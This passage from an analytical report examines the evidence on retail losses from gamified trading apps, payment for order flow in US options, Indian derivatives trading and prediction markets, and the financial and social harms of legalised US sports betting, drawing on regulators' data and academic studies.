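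The ruling concerned consent under data protection law, so it does not make all marketing to problem gamblers lawful. The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court. It also held that profiling RTM for marketing was not necessarily unlawful, which leaves open that some profiling is. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the court's side remarks may allow another line of argument.

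### Points and top-traded lists

A trading app may earn more when its customers trade more, for example through payment for order flow, even if it does not take the other side of their trades and so does not profit directly from their losses. Customers pay the spread on each trade, so encouraging them to trade more can cost them money even if the app never recommends a bad investment.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect than the lawsuits do. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) describes an experiment in which 2,430 Canadians each received $10,000 in pretend money, which they could invest in up to six fictitious stocks and trade over seven simulated weeks. Part of their real payment depended on how much they had at the end, so they had a reason to trade carefully.

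Some participants earned points for buying or selling. The points had almost no value, but these participants made 39% more trades than a control group that used the same simulation without points. Others saw a list of the most traded stocks. They traded no more often than the control group, but they were 14% more likely to buy and sell the listed stocks.

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the features probably caused these differences. But the figures measure trading, not losses. The Commission infers the harm from earlier research by Barber and Odean, who found in 2000 that investors who traded more tended to earn lower returns. If each trade costs $1 in spread, a person who would have made 100 trades pays $39 more after a 39% increase. The simulation was too short to show whether the effect would fade once people got used to the points, or grow if they used the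 app every day.

*Gamification Revisited* (2024), a later Ontario experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, tested features that show people what others are doing. Participants with a social feed did 12% more of their trading, by volume, in stocks that the app promoted. Those with copy trading, which lets one user copy another's trades, did 18% more.

Similar features can also help investors. In the Ontario Securities Commission's third study of game-like features, more than 4,000 people invested a hypothetical $10,000 across eight stocks. Some received badges for spreading their money more widely, and others saw a diversification score, a leaderboard or progress towards a goal. Each feature increased diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%. A ban on all points and badges would therefore remove some useful designs, and a rule based on what a feature rewards would be better targeted.

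The Commission's 2022 report also asked regulators to consider whether some features resemble recommendations. A self-directed trading app carries out its customers' orders without advising them. If a list of popular stocks influences people much as advice does, there is a case for giving the app some of an adviser's duties.

The Ontario Securities Commission has since examined how trading platforms use these techniques and told the firms about any changes they had to make. In *OSC releases findings on digital engagement practices in online investing*, a senior official, Matthew Onyeaju, said firms need safeguards against uses that could encourage excessive trading or speculation.

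### Staged wins on Polymarket

A company can also influence people before they open its app. In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Polymarket had paid online creators to make videos of fake winning bets. The newspaper interviewed creators and analysed more than 1,100 TikTok videos from ten of them. According to CBS News' *Polymarket launches probe after Wall Street Journal report alleges deceptive marketing* (2026), most of the videos showed fake trades on dummy websites, and the newspaper said they falsely showed customers winning a total of $1.9 million. TechSpot's *Polymarket paid influencers to fake winning bets* (2026) adds that Polymarket made the payments over several months. Polymarket told CBS News that it was auditing its promotional content.

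The false winnings average about $1,700 per video. In the Pew sample, only 7% of accounts made more than $1,000 in six weeks, so a viewer who thought the videos were typical would greatly overestimate the chance of a large profit. This is the clearest example here of misleading people, because the wins never happened. The newspaper's figures do not show how many viewers opened an account or how much they lost.

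Polymarket could have created much the same impression without staging any videos. Hundreds of thousands of its accounts have made a profit, so it could fill a feed with real wins and leave out the larger number of people who lost. A rule against false advertising would stop the staged videos, but it might not stop Polymarket from showing only the real winners.

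## What do retail options traders lose, and does payment for order flow make it worse?

Trading firms often pay commission-free trading apps for sending them customers' orders, a practice called payment for order flow (PFOF). Options account for two-thirds of all PFOF in the United States, according to *Roundtable on Options Market Structure* (2026), a research note by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

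An option contract gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. Each contract normally covers 100 shares, so an option priced at $1.00 per share costs $100.

### From the app to the exchange

Before a customer can buy a call option through an app, the broker must ask about the customer's income, net worth, experience and goals, and decide which kinds of options trades to allow, as Katten's *Navigating the Future of US Options Markets* explains. When the customer places an order, the broker sends it to a wholesaler, a trading firm that pays brokers for retail orders and executes them. Virtually all American retail options orders are handled this way.

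Wholesalers can fill orders for shares privately, but options must trade on an exchange. There are 18 options exchanges, and a wholesaler usually has an affiliated market maker on them, so it can pick an exchange where its affiliate is likely to get the order. Some exchanges guarantee the affiliate a share of the order, such as 40%, if it quotes the best price. Others give a designated market maker first claim on orders of up to five contracts, on the same condition. The wholesaler can also start a price improvement auction, in which other firms may offer the customer a better price than the public quote. Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya (2022), in *Retail Trading in Options and the Rise of the Big Three Wholesalers*, argue that competition in these auctions is often so weak that the wholesaler in effect trades with the order it bought.

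If the best bid and ask are 94 cents and $1.06, the midpoint is $1.00, and a customer who buys at the ask pays $106 for a contract worth about $100. Miller's *New Research Reveals High Option Trading Fees and Barriers to Competition* summarises a study by economists Thomas Ernst and Chester Spatt in which the broker earned an average of about 40 cents per contract. At that rate, the wholesaler and its affiliate receive the other $5.60 of the customer's $6, from which they must pay exchange fees and hedging costs.

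The coin example from the beginning shows why a trading firm would pay for such an order. When one taker in ten knew how the coin had landed, the maker had to ask 55 cents for heads to break even. A wholesaler that receives orders only from people who don't know the result can sell to them at 54 cents, one cent below the public price, pay their broker one cent and still make three.

But the makers in the public market now face a larger share of informed takers. If the wholesaler takes half of the uninformed takers, the informed share of the rest rises from 10% to 18%, and the public ask has to rise from 55 cents to 59. A customer who then buys from the wholesaler at 55 cents pays four cents less than the public quote, but the same price they would have paid if every order had gone to the public market. The discount from the public quote can therefore be a poor measure of what the customer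 gained.

Programs do nearly all the quoting. American exchanges sent out 131 billion options messages on a typical day in December 2025, or more than five million per second of normal trading hours. A few firms buy most retail options orders. Bryzgalova and colleagues found that three wholesalers, Citadel, Susquehanna and Wolverine, made nearly 90% of the payments for options order flow, and Ernst and Spatt found that Citadel and Susquehanna bought over 70% of retail options orders.

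### What a trade costs

In the trades that Bryzgalova and colleagues studied, options expiring in less than a week had an average bid-ask spread of 12.6%. If the midpoint is $1.00, the bid is 93.7 cents and the ask is $1.063. Someone who buys one contract, which covers 100 shares, and immediately sells it pays $106.30 and gets back $93.70. The $12.60 loss is 11.9% of the outlay, the same percentage as for the Kalshi taker who faced a ten-cent spread. A customer who holds the option until it expires trades only once, so the spread costs half as much, $6.30.

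By comparison, buying and then selling $100 of shares in a large American company would cost less than four cents. The options that look cheapest are often the most expensive to trade. The average spread was 23.6% for trades worth $250 or less. It was 28% for options that would pay out only after a small move in the share price.

These are costs at the quoted prices. Many customers get something better, and how much better depends heavily on their broker.

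### What American traders lose

Brokers don't publish their customers' profits, so Bryzgalova and colleagues had to find retail trades in the public record. They used a marker that shows when a trade went through a price improvement auction. As a check, they looked at outages at large retail brokers and found that the number of these trades fell sharply.

Retail options traders lost $2.1 billion between November 2019 and June 2021, assuming they held each position for ten days. Over the same period they paid $6.5 billion in trading costs, measured as the difference between the price they got and the midpoint of the bid and ask prices. The two figures overlap, because the researchers attribute most of the loss to these costs. If the $2.1 billion includes all of them, the same trades would have made about $4.4 billion at midpoint prices. Commissions were about $950 million, so a customer who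 looked only at commissions would have missed most of the cost.

The auction trades made up somewhat more than 30% of estimated retail volume, so total losses were probably larger. Retail traders who bought short-term options lost money, while those who sold them made significant profits even after costs. The market for longshots on Kalshi and Polymarket is similar. But selling options can look safe for years before a large loss in a single day, and 20 months is a short time to judge it.

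Options that expire on the day they are traded now account for over 28% of American options volume. They attract traders because a small premium can multiply within hours if the market moves the right way. Davies's *Zero-day-to-expiry options* describes a study of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, after those options began to expire every weekday in May 2022. Same-day contracts made up more than 75% of retail trading in these options, and retail traders lost about $350,000 a day, or $125 million in total.

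Retail losses on same-day S&P 500 options are smaller than one might expect for such a popular product. By comparison, retail users of Kalshi parlays lost almost $1 million a day in the first four months of 2026. The S&P 500 is one of the most heavily traded indices, which helps to keep spreads narrow, so its same-day options may well be cheaper to trade than those on a single company's shares. Options that expire so soon are risky, but the buyer's average loss depends on the option's price.

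### What India's regulator found

The most complete evidence comes from India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which can link a person's trades, costs and declared income. Its latest figures, in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), cover 7.86 million people at 15 large brokers, about 90% of all individual traders in Indian share and index derivatives. Of these people, 93% traded only options.

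In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of these traders lost money after costs, down from 90.9% the year before. Their combined loss also fell, to ₹917 billion (roughly $10 billion), and 92% of it came from options. The number of traders fell by 20% over the same year, after SEBI tightened its rules, and many of the smallest traders left. The share who lost money may therefore have fallen because the mix of traders changed, rather than because people traded better. The average loss per trader rose slightly, to ₹117,000.

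About three-quarters of traders in the study had declared incomes below ₹500,000 a year, and they accounted for 53% of all losses. This works out to an average loss of about ₹82,000 each, or at least a sixth of a year's income. The estimate is rough because SEBI had income data for only 55% of the sample and people can understate their income. The typical loss was much smaller than the average, since 23% of traders accounted for nearly 90% of losses.

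SEBI publishes a second total, ₹722 billion, which covers all individual traders but leaves out brokerage, exchange charges and taxes. The traders in the 15-broker sample paid about ₹250 billion in these costs. Without them, their loss would have been about ₹670 billion, or ₹745 billion when scaled up to the whole market, so the two totals agree fairly well.

Before costs, 82.1% of traders lost money. Outlook Money reports that costs turned about 440,000 people's profits into losses.

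According to Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained*, about 90% of people who kept trading after two straight years of losses lost again the next year. Around 90% of all traders lose in any given year, so past losers did about as badly as everyone else, much like the habitual longshot buyers on Polymarket.

### Did algorithms win the money?

Individuals were the only large group that lost money. Firms trading with their own money made ₹445 billion before costs in the year to March 2026, and foreign investment funds made ₹139 billion. "Algo entities" earned 99% of these two groups' profits.

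SEBI counts a firm as an algo entity if it placed at least one algorithmic order during the year, even if it made most of its money on trades chosen by people. Algorithms may therefore have earned less than 99% of the profits. Still, among firms trading with their own money, more than half placed no algorithmic orders, and together those firms earned almost nothing. Ten firms earned about three-quarters of the whole group's profit.

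Using an algorithm did not guarantee a profit. Over two years, individuals whom SEBI classed as algo entities lost ₹517 billion, or 30% of all individuals' losses before costs. Many of them probably never chose to use an algorithm, because the label includes customers whose brokers automatically closed their positions at the end of the day. These losses are consistent with the evidence on Polymarket's bots. As with Polymarket, the figures don't show how many of the profitable programs used AI.

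### The Jane Street case

In July 2025, SEBI issued an interim order accusing Jane Street, one of the best-known algorithmic trading firms, of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. The order alleged that the American firm had made about ₹48 billion unlawfully, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

In a simple version of the alleged strategy, a trader first buys bank shares to push the index up, while also buying temporarily cheap options that pay out if the index falls. The trader then sells the shares, the index drops, and the trader makes more on the options than they lose on the shares. The method resembles the last-second pushes on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts.

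Jane Street disputes the allegation. It told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that earlier investigations by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). SEBI barred the firm from trading in India but lifted the ban after Jane Street put the disputed amount in escrow.

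Jane Street now wants detailed order records, including who was on the other side of its trades, to prepare its defence. According to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026), SEBI called the amount of data "absurd" and argued that the identities don't matter because nobody has alleged collusion. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026. No court or tribunal has yet decided whether Jane Street manipulated the index, and SEBI said the matter was still under investigation.

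Even if SEBI's allegations against Jane Street are true, the manipulation could explain only a small part of what individual traders lost. The alleged gains equal about 5% of those traders' losses before costs in the year to March 2025 alone. Most of the losses would remain even if every firm followed the rules.

### Why brokers earn more from options than from shares

American brokers have a strong reason to prefer customers who trade options. In Miller's summary, Ernst and Spatt found that a broker earns about 40 cents per 100 shares on an options order and 20 cents on an order for shares. They estimate that a dollar invested in options can earn the broker ten times as much as a dollar invested in shares, because an option costs far less than the shares it covers.

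For example, if a customer spent $1,000 on 20 shares at $50, the broker would earn four cents. If the customer instead bought one option contract at $10 a share, the broker would earn 40 cents. With ten contracts at $1 a share, the broker would earn $4, if the payment per contract were the same. Cheap options are usually close to expiry, so the customer may also be back the next week to buy more.

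Payment for order flow (PFOF) gives brokers an incentive to promote the options that cost customers the most to trade. Some brokers seem to respond to it. Robinhood, for instance, presented weekly options as the default choice. But researchers have not measured how many options trades would disappear without PFOF. A broker that charged a fee for each contract would also earn more when its customers traded more.

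### Do brokers that take more PFOF get worse prices?

Huang and Schwarz (2026) used their own money to place about 7,000 options orders through six brokers between March and June 2024 and compare their prices. The gap between the best and worst brokers was 89% of the quoted spread. Huang and Schwarz had expected every broker to get the same prices, because the orders trade on the same exchanges and wholesalers have to remove customers' identities before the orders trade.

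The last column applies their results to the option with a $1.00 midpoint and a 12.6-cent spread. It shows the cost of buying and selling one contract, excluding commissions and fees.

| Broker | PFOF per contract | Price improvement, share of spread | Cost of a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 0¢ | 51.5% | −$0.38 |
| Fidelity | 10.1¢ | 40.5% | $2.39 |
| Schwab | 45.7¢ | 33.2% | $4.23 |
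| TD Ameritrade | 39.3¢ | 19.0% | $7.81 |
| E*Trade | 38.9¢ | 18.8% | $7.86 |
| Robinhood | 65.8¢ | 7.2% | $10.79 |

A price improvement of 50% means the customer trades at the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, and Vanguard's customers did slightly better than that. Brokers that received more payment for order flow generally got worse prices for their customers, with a correlation of −0.91.

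Wholesalers can treat brokers differently without revealing any customer's name. They decide how often to send a broker's orders to an auction and at what price the auction starts, and these two choices explained 90% of the differences between brokers. About 75% of Vanguard orders went to auction, compared with 25% of Robinhood orders. This suggests that the earlier loss estimates, which were based on auction trades, tend to miss customers of the brokers with the worst prices.

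Six brokers are too few to show that PFOF caused the differences. Wholesalers might, for example, offer worse prices to a broker whose customers tend to be better informed. Huang and Schwarz checked for this and found it explained very little of the differences. Robinhood reports an average price improvement of 12.5% across all its orders, which would lower its cost in the table to $9.45 but leave it in last place.

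SEC staff note that other critics say the study overstated typical costs and left out too many orders. The experiment covered only orders that execute immediately, which Huang and Schwarz estimate at 62% of executed retail volume. Customers who post a price and wait may fare differently. A similar experiment with shares found that PFOF explained very little of the difference in prices between brokers, so PFOF doesn't always come with bad prices. In options, the link between PFOF and bad prices probably depends on wide spreads and weak competition between wholesalers.

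The payments are also too small to account for the gap. Robinhood would receive $1.32 for the round trip in the table, but its customer would pay about $11 more than Vanguard's. Even with a five-cent spread, the gap would be about $4.40. Most of the difference presumably goes to the wholesaler and its affiliate. Giving customers the PFOF would therefore help them only a little, and a ban would help them much only if it changed how wholesalers treat orders.

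### Is free trading worth it?

The main argument for payment for order flow (PFOF) is that customers trade for free and still get better prices than the public quote. *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder*, a City AM opinion piece, argues that market makers compete for retail orders and so often offer better prices than exchanges. Opponents reply that a broker should choose where to send an order based on what is best for the customer, not on who pays the broker.

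Whether commission-free trading saves money depends on the spread. Huang and Schwarz compare a broker that charges no commission and gets a 10% price improvement with one that charges $1 per contract and gets 50%. On an option with a five-cent spread, each contract costs $2 to trade at the commission-free broker and $1 at the other. If the spread is one cent, the commission-free broker costs 40 cents and the other still costs $1. The two cost the same when the spread is 2.5 cents. Commission-free trading may thus save money for people who trade the most popular options but cost more for people who trade obscure ones.

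Customers can't easily make this comparison because brokers don't publish the prices they get on options. Huang and Schwarz propose that the order screen show the estimated total cost in dollars before the customer trades. This would keep zero-commission trading available while showing customers what it costs them.

Clear charges would not stop most people from losing, though. Indian traders pay brokerage (44% of their transaction costs) and a transaction tax (another 27%), yet they still trade in huge numbers, and nearly nine in ten lose. Payment for order flow probably makes options more expensive for some American customers, but it is not the main reason options buyers lose money.

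### Where PFOF is legal

A European Union rule in force since 28 March 2024 bans payment for order flow, in which investment firms take payment for sending retail customers' orders to a particular venue, as JD Supra's *How does revised MiFIR address PFOF?* (2024) explains. Germany used a temporary exemption until 30 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin outlines key dos and don'ts for neobrokers after the PFOF ban* (2026).

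Firms may look for ways around the ban on payment for order flow (PFOF). PayTechLaw's *The PFOF ban comes into force* describes an arrangement in which a trading venue charges unusually high fees and passes the profit to a broker in the same corporate group, so the broker still receives the money, as it did with PFOF. The ban applies even if the customer chooses the venue.

Trade Republic, a large German broker, now says it compares prices across exchanges and charges a €1 settlement fee per trade, or €2 if the customer chooses the exchange (Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold*). A small, visible fee can evidently support a popular trading app. It will take longer to establish whether customers also get better prices.

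Britain banned payment for order flow more than a decade ago, but the country's Financial Conduct Authority said in March 2026 that it was reviewing its position, according to City AM.

PFOF remains legal in the United States. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires brokers to seek the most favourable price they reasonably can, and in 2021 it told them not to accept PFOF on terms that reduce price improvement. Huang and Schwarz find it hard to reconcile these duties with their results. Some brokers state that they don't negotiate a trade-off between PFOF and price improvement, while others state that no such trade-off exists.

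In December 2022, the SEC proposed sending many retail share orders to auctions and writing its own best-execution rule. It withdrew both proposals in June 2025. The auctions would not have covered options. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, had cited the options market as an example of better treatment for retail orders because options trade on exchanges.

The SEC discussed options again at a public roundtable in April 2026, where speakers disagreed about payment for order flow (PFOF), according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). CTC, a market maker, told the SEC that PFOF heavily influences where orders go. CTC competes with the large wholesalers and would gain from some changes, but it knows the market well.

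In June, the SEC proposed scrapping the rule that stops exchanges from trading at prices worse than the best one displayed elsewhere (Law360, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). Huang and Schwarz had warned that without this rule, retail customers could lose the only clear minimum standard for the prices they get. The proposal concerns shares (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule*), so it would not change the rules for options.

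In October 2026, the SEC also approved the listing of a new product, binary options on companies' key performance indicators, as Atkins (2026) announced in *Statement on the Commission’s Approval of a Proposed Rule Change*. These options look much like bets because each pays a fixed sum or nothing, as an event contract on Kalshi does.

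## How much harm does gambling do, and to whom?

The amount people lose gambling is a poor measure of how much it hurts them, because a $1,000 loss that only annoys one person can make another miss a rent payment. Researchers therefore look at whether people later fall behind on loans, go bankrupt, become ill, attack a partner or kill themselves. Some of these harms fall on people who never placed a bet, such as a gambler's children.

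Most of the evidence comes from American sports betting, which spread from state to state after the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban in 2018. This evidence shows fairly clearly that legal online betting reduces saving and causes a small share of people to fall behind on their debts. The evidence on bankruptcy and domestic violence is weaker, and research on prediction markets has barely begun.

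### Gambling disorder

The manual that American psychiatrists use lists nine symptoms of gambling disorder, including chasing losses, lying about gambling, needing larger bets to get the same excitement, and putting a job or relationship at risk. A person who has at least four symptoms within a year generally meets the definition. Surveys often use the Problem Gambling Severity Index instead. It has nine questions, such as how often the person has bet more than they could afford to lose, and each answer is scored from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always). A total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling, and a total of 1 to 7 indicates some risk.

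Neither test measures financial harm directly. A rich person can lose $50,000 a year without any symptoms, while a poor person with only one or two symptoms may be unable to pay the rent after losing $300.

In one study of online sports gamblers, 16% met the clinical criteria for gambling disorder and another 13% showed some signs of a problem, according to Money's *Credit Scores Fall and Bankruptcies Climb in States With Legal Sports Gambling*. These are percentages of gamblers, not of the public. If 10% of adults bet on sports online, 16% of them would be 1.6% of all adults.

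### Where the money comes from

In Connecticut, people who have a gambling problem or are at risk of one make up 7% of residents but supply 71% of the state's legal gambling revenue, according to a study by Rachel Volberg reported in Fortune. They therefore lose, on average, more than 30 times as much as other residents, many of whom don't gamble at all. The figures cover all legal gambling, not just sports betting.

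The sportsbook PointsBet made 70% of its profits from 0.5% of its customers in its 2019 financial year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*. Daily Citizen belongs to Focus on the Family, a Christian advocacy group.

Shares of profit can make losses look more concentrated than they are, because a sportsbook's profit is the money some customers lose minus the money others win. Suppose one customer loses $700, nine others lose $100 each, and a few more win $600 between them. The sportsbook makes $1,000, so the customer who lost $700 accounts for 70% of its profit but only 44% of the $1,600 lost.

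Bettors with below-median savings, past overdrafts and heavier debts spend twice as large a share of their income on sports betting as better-off bettors do, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026).

### How researchers isolate the effect of legal betting

Americans' finances changed for many reasons after 2018, so comparing a state before and after it legalised betting can't isolate the effect of betting. Most of the studies below use difference-in-differences instead. Suppose the share of people behind on a debt rises from 10% to 12% in a state that legalises betting, and from 9% to 10.5% in a state that does not. The share rose by 2 percentage points in the first state and 1.5 in the second, so researchers would attribute the extra 0.5 points to legal betting. States legalised at different times, so researchers can repeat this comparison, which makes a single coincidence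 less likely to explain the result.

The method assumes that both states would have changed by the same amount if neither had legalised. Researchers can check whether the two followed the same trend before legalisation, but this doesn't prove that they would have kept doing so. The pandemic may have broken this assumption, because it affected states differently just as many were legalising. Jennifer Shatley, who runs an industry association for responsible gambling, raised this objection with Fortune.

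If people in the second state drive to the first to bet, legal betting caused some of the second state's 1.5-point rise, and the estimate of 0.5 is too low. An estimate can also be too low if the comparison state legalised betting earlier and harm builds up over time. The comparison state is then still getting worse, and subtracting its change hides some of the harm in the state that legalised later. Newer versions of the method avoid such comparisons.

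### Less saving

*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) used bank and credit card records from about 230,000 households to study 26 legalisations of online betting between 2018 and 2023. After legalisation, households' net deposits into brokerage accounts fell by about 14% relative to those of households elsewhere. Spending on lotteries and other online gambling did not fall, and spending on restaurants, cable television and other entertainment rose.

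One study estimated how much investment each dollar of betting replaced, using the fact that men do about 75% of sports betting. It compared households whose account holder was probably a man with those whose account holder was probably a woman, in the same state and quarter. It estimated that each dollar deposited with a sportsbook reduced net investment by just under a dollar. This estimate would be wrong if something else reduced men's investment relative to women's when their state legalised betting.

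Households that ever bet after legalisation deposited an average of $180 per quarter. A household that would otherwise have invested all of that at 5% a year would have about $9,000 less after ten years. This is a real cost, but it would not ruin most such households. Only 7.65% of households in the sample ever bet, according to a presentation by Baker and colleagues.

Baker and colleagues also found that betting displaced significantly more investment in households that were already short of money.

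The estimates have also changed between drafts. 401(k) Specialist's *Sports Betting Legalization a Big Loser for Retirement Balances* described an early version in which each dollar bet reduced investment by two dollars. The 2024 draft reported that financially constrained households ran up about $368 more credit card debt than other households and overdrew their accounts more often. The abstract of the 2026 version by Baker and colleagues omits both results and reports that the effects were concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings. The fall in investment is the more secure finding because it appears in every version.

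### More debt, and perhaps more bankruptcy

Two studies of credit reports found that online betting makes some people fall behind on debts, but their estimates of how many differ. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio) used the records of about 7 million people. *Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used a 5% sample of American credit reports and accounted for people who cross state lines to bet.

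| Change after online betting became legal | Hollenbeck and colleagues | Goss and Mangrum |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Average down about 12 points | Median down 0.9 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Credit card delinquency rate | Up 27% | Up 8% among under-40s; no clear change overall |
| Car loan delinquency rate | Up 25% | Up 6% |
| Bankruptcy | Up about 25% | No consistent increase |

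The first column's percentages come from Daily Citizen's account of an earlier version. The two studies also compare different things. Hollenbeck and colleagues measured the effect of adding online betting where in-person betting was already legal. In the 2024 draft described by UCLA Anderson Review, only eight states had in-person betting without online betting, which is a small comparison group.

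A 12-point fall in the average credit score is hard to believe. Goss and Mangrum found that legalisation raised the share of people making a sportsbook deposit in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points. If only those new bettors were affected, their scores would have to fall by almost 390 points on average, on a scale about 500 points long. Even if 15% of adults bet, the higher of two survey estimates Goss and Mangrum cite, their scores would have to fall by 80 points on average.

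The disagreement over bankruptcy may be smaller than it looks. Bankruptcy is rare, so a 25% increase is only about one more bankruptcy per 10,000 people. Goss and Mangrum measured the share of people with any bankruptcy on their credit report, where bankruptcies stay for years. If one extra person in 10,000 went bankrupt every quarter, that share would rise by only 0.12 percentage points in three years. Their estimate has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.1 points, so it can't rule out an increase of the size that Hollenbeck and colleagues found. Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association, a trade group, told Fortune that earlier research on physical casinos found no significant link between gambling and bankruptcy. That research has limited relevance to gambling on a phone.

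In Goss and Mangrum's more modest main result, the share of people at least 90 days late on any debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from a base of 10.7%. The increase began about a year after legalisation and reached half a percentage point after three years.

Liberty Street Economics' *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026) prominently features an estimate that serious delinquency rose by about 10 percentage points among new bettors, roughly doubling their risk, but this is probably too high. The estimate divides an overall increase of 0.31 points by the 3.1% of people who took up betting. That 3.1% counts people who deposit in a particular quarter, and more people bet over a whole year. If legal betting affected 10% of adults, the increase among them would be about 3 points.

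One of Goss and Mangrum's results is hard to explain by betting. In counties outside the legal states but within 15 miles of one, the share of people making deposits rose by only 0.44 percentage points, but credit card delinquency among cardholders under 40 rose by 1.25 points, more than in the legal states themselves. For betting to explain this, young cardholders near the border would have to take up betting at almost three times the average rate, and every new bettor among them would have to fall seriously behind. Goss and Mangrum suggest that legal states use betting taxes to help people with gambling problems, while their neighbours do not. That could make each bettor near the border worse off, but the number of delinquent bettors still can't exceed the number of bettors. Some other trend was probably hurting young people in those counties, and it may have affected the main estimates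 too.

### Violence at home

Card and Dahl found in 2011 that reports of men attacking their partners rose when the local American football team lost a game that bookmakers had expected it to win. In *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence*, Arnesen and Matsuzawa (2025) asked whether legal betting makes this increase larger. They used reports from 2,447 police agencies on Sundays during the football seasons from 2011 to 2022.

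Upset losses increased reported violence at home by more where betting was legal. The difference was about 10 percentage points according to the abstract and 6 to 7 according to the text. The larger number seems to be the extra reaction to the upset. The smaller one subtracts an estimated fall of about 4 points in reported violence after legalisation on Sundays without a local game. The study therefore suggests that betting makes upset losses more dangerous, but it doesn't show that legalisation increased violence at home overall.

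Several details suggest that losing bets is part of the cause. The effect appeared in states with mobile betting but not in those with only in-person betting, and it was larger just after typical paydays. Violence did not rise on Sunday mornings, before the games. But the researchers could not observe who had bet, and financial loss may not be the only cause. Betting may also make fans care more about their team. Rice University's *Legal sports betting linked to sharp increases in violent crime, study finds* reports on a separate study in which crime also rose around stressful games, such as those that went into overtime.

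The absolute numbers are small. With legal betting, an upset loss added about 0.04 reported incidents per 100,000 people, and a typical team has about one upset loss a season. In a city of a million people, that means one more reported incident every two or three years. The true number is higher, since many victims never call the police.

### Hunger, illness and calls for help

In *Wagering the Bread Money*, Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026) estimated that legal sports betting in nine states left another 284,000 households without enough food. The effect lasted three to five months during football seasons and was larger among adults aged 25 to 44. It seemed to result from financial distress rather than worse mental health or less work. The study relied on self-reported survey data and had no records of who bet, as *Legal Sports Betting Linked To Food Insecurity, Study Finds* points out. The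 seasonal pattern is still good evidence that sport was involved, because few other causes of hunger follow the football calendar.

There is less evidence on illness. One comparison of states found no meaningful effect of legal sports betting on drinking or smoking among adults as a whole, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The hidden cost of the mobile sports betting and binge drinking*. But a result for all adults can hide a serious effect on a few heavy gamblers. Suicide is rarer still, so even a large increase among people with gambling disorder could fail to show up in a state's total.

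Calls to New Jersey's gambling helpline nearly quadrupled between 2018, when the state legalised sports betting, and September 2024, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026). Such increases probably reflect both more gambling problems and more awareness of helplines, which states with legal betting often promote with part of the tax revenue.

### Enjoyment, misjudgement and self-control

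The gambling industry's main defence is that betting is entertainment. Maloney told Fortune that customers see it as good value for their entertainment dollars, not as an investment. Studies of saving cannot show whether this is true, because someone who starts spending $180 a quarter on concerts may also save less.

Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, ran an experiment to separate enjoyment from two kinds of error. The errors are being too optimistic about winning and betting more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. The trial ran from April to October 2024 with 444 frequent bettors, who linked their sportsbook accounts to the study and answered three surveys over two months.

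The researchers measured optimism by asking participants to predict their future returns and comparing the predictions with their actual returns. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar staked. At that rate, someone who stakes $1,000 a month thinks the entertainment is free but pays $75 a month for it. This is hard to reconcile with Maloney's claim, at least for frequent bettors.

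A mistaken belief does not always make a bet a bad purchase. Suppose a person gets $4 worth of enjoyment from staking another $100. They place the bet because they think it costs nothing on average, but it actually costs $7.50, which leaves them $3.50 worse off. If they get $10 worth of enjoyment instead, they are better off despite the mistake.

Participants varied widely around these averages. About 9% were too pessimistic, while 10% overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar. People who bet on parlays were much more overoptimistic than others. This supports the idea that combined bets confuse people, though overoptimistic people may instead be drawn to parlays.

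The researchers measured self-control using a payment for betting less, called the Bet Less Bonus. A person with no self-control problem would value the bonus for the money it brought, minus any fun they gave up to earn it. The bonus should be worth more to people who expect to bet more than they want to, because it also helps them stick to their plan. On average, participants valued it 12% more than they would have without a self-control problem. The researchers found no sign that participants underestimated how much they would bet later.

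When the researchers expressed both errors as a cost per dollar bet, overoptimism cost bettors much more than self-control problems did, even though public debate about gambling concentrates on addiction. This result is for the average frequent bettor, and a severe problem in a few people would barely change that average. People with gambling disorder may also have been less willing to share their accounts. The participants were better educated than typical weekly bettors and showed less bias on survey questions, so the researchers think their estimates are too low for bettors in general.

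They then used the results to calculate the tax that would best correct for these errors. It came to about 5 cents per dollar staked, compared with an average of 2 cents in 2023, and would reduce betting by 31%. In this model, then, more than two-thirds of the betting is worth its full cost to the people who do it. A uniform tax also makes betting more expensive for people who don't make these errors, and it provided only about half the benefit of an ideal policy that affected only the people who do.

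The experiment also tested two remedies that sportsbooks favour. Some participants saw a summary of their past wins and losses, but this did not make their predictions more realistic. On average, they already knew how they had done and still expected to do better in future. Other participants had to decide whether to set a limit on their betting. This helped some people, but many who recognised their self-control problem chose no limit, perhaps because they wanted to stay flexible.

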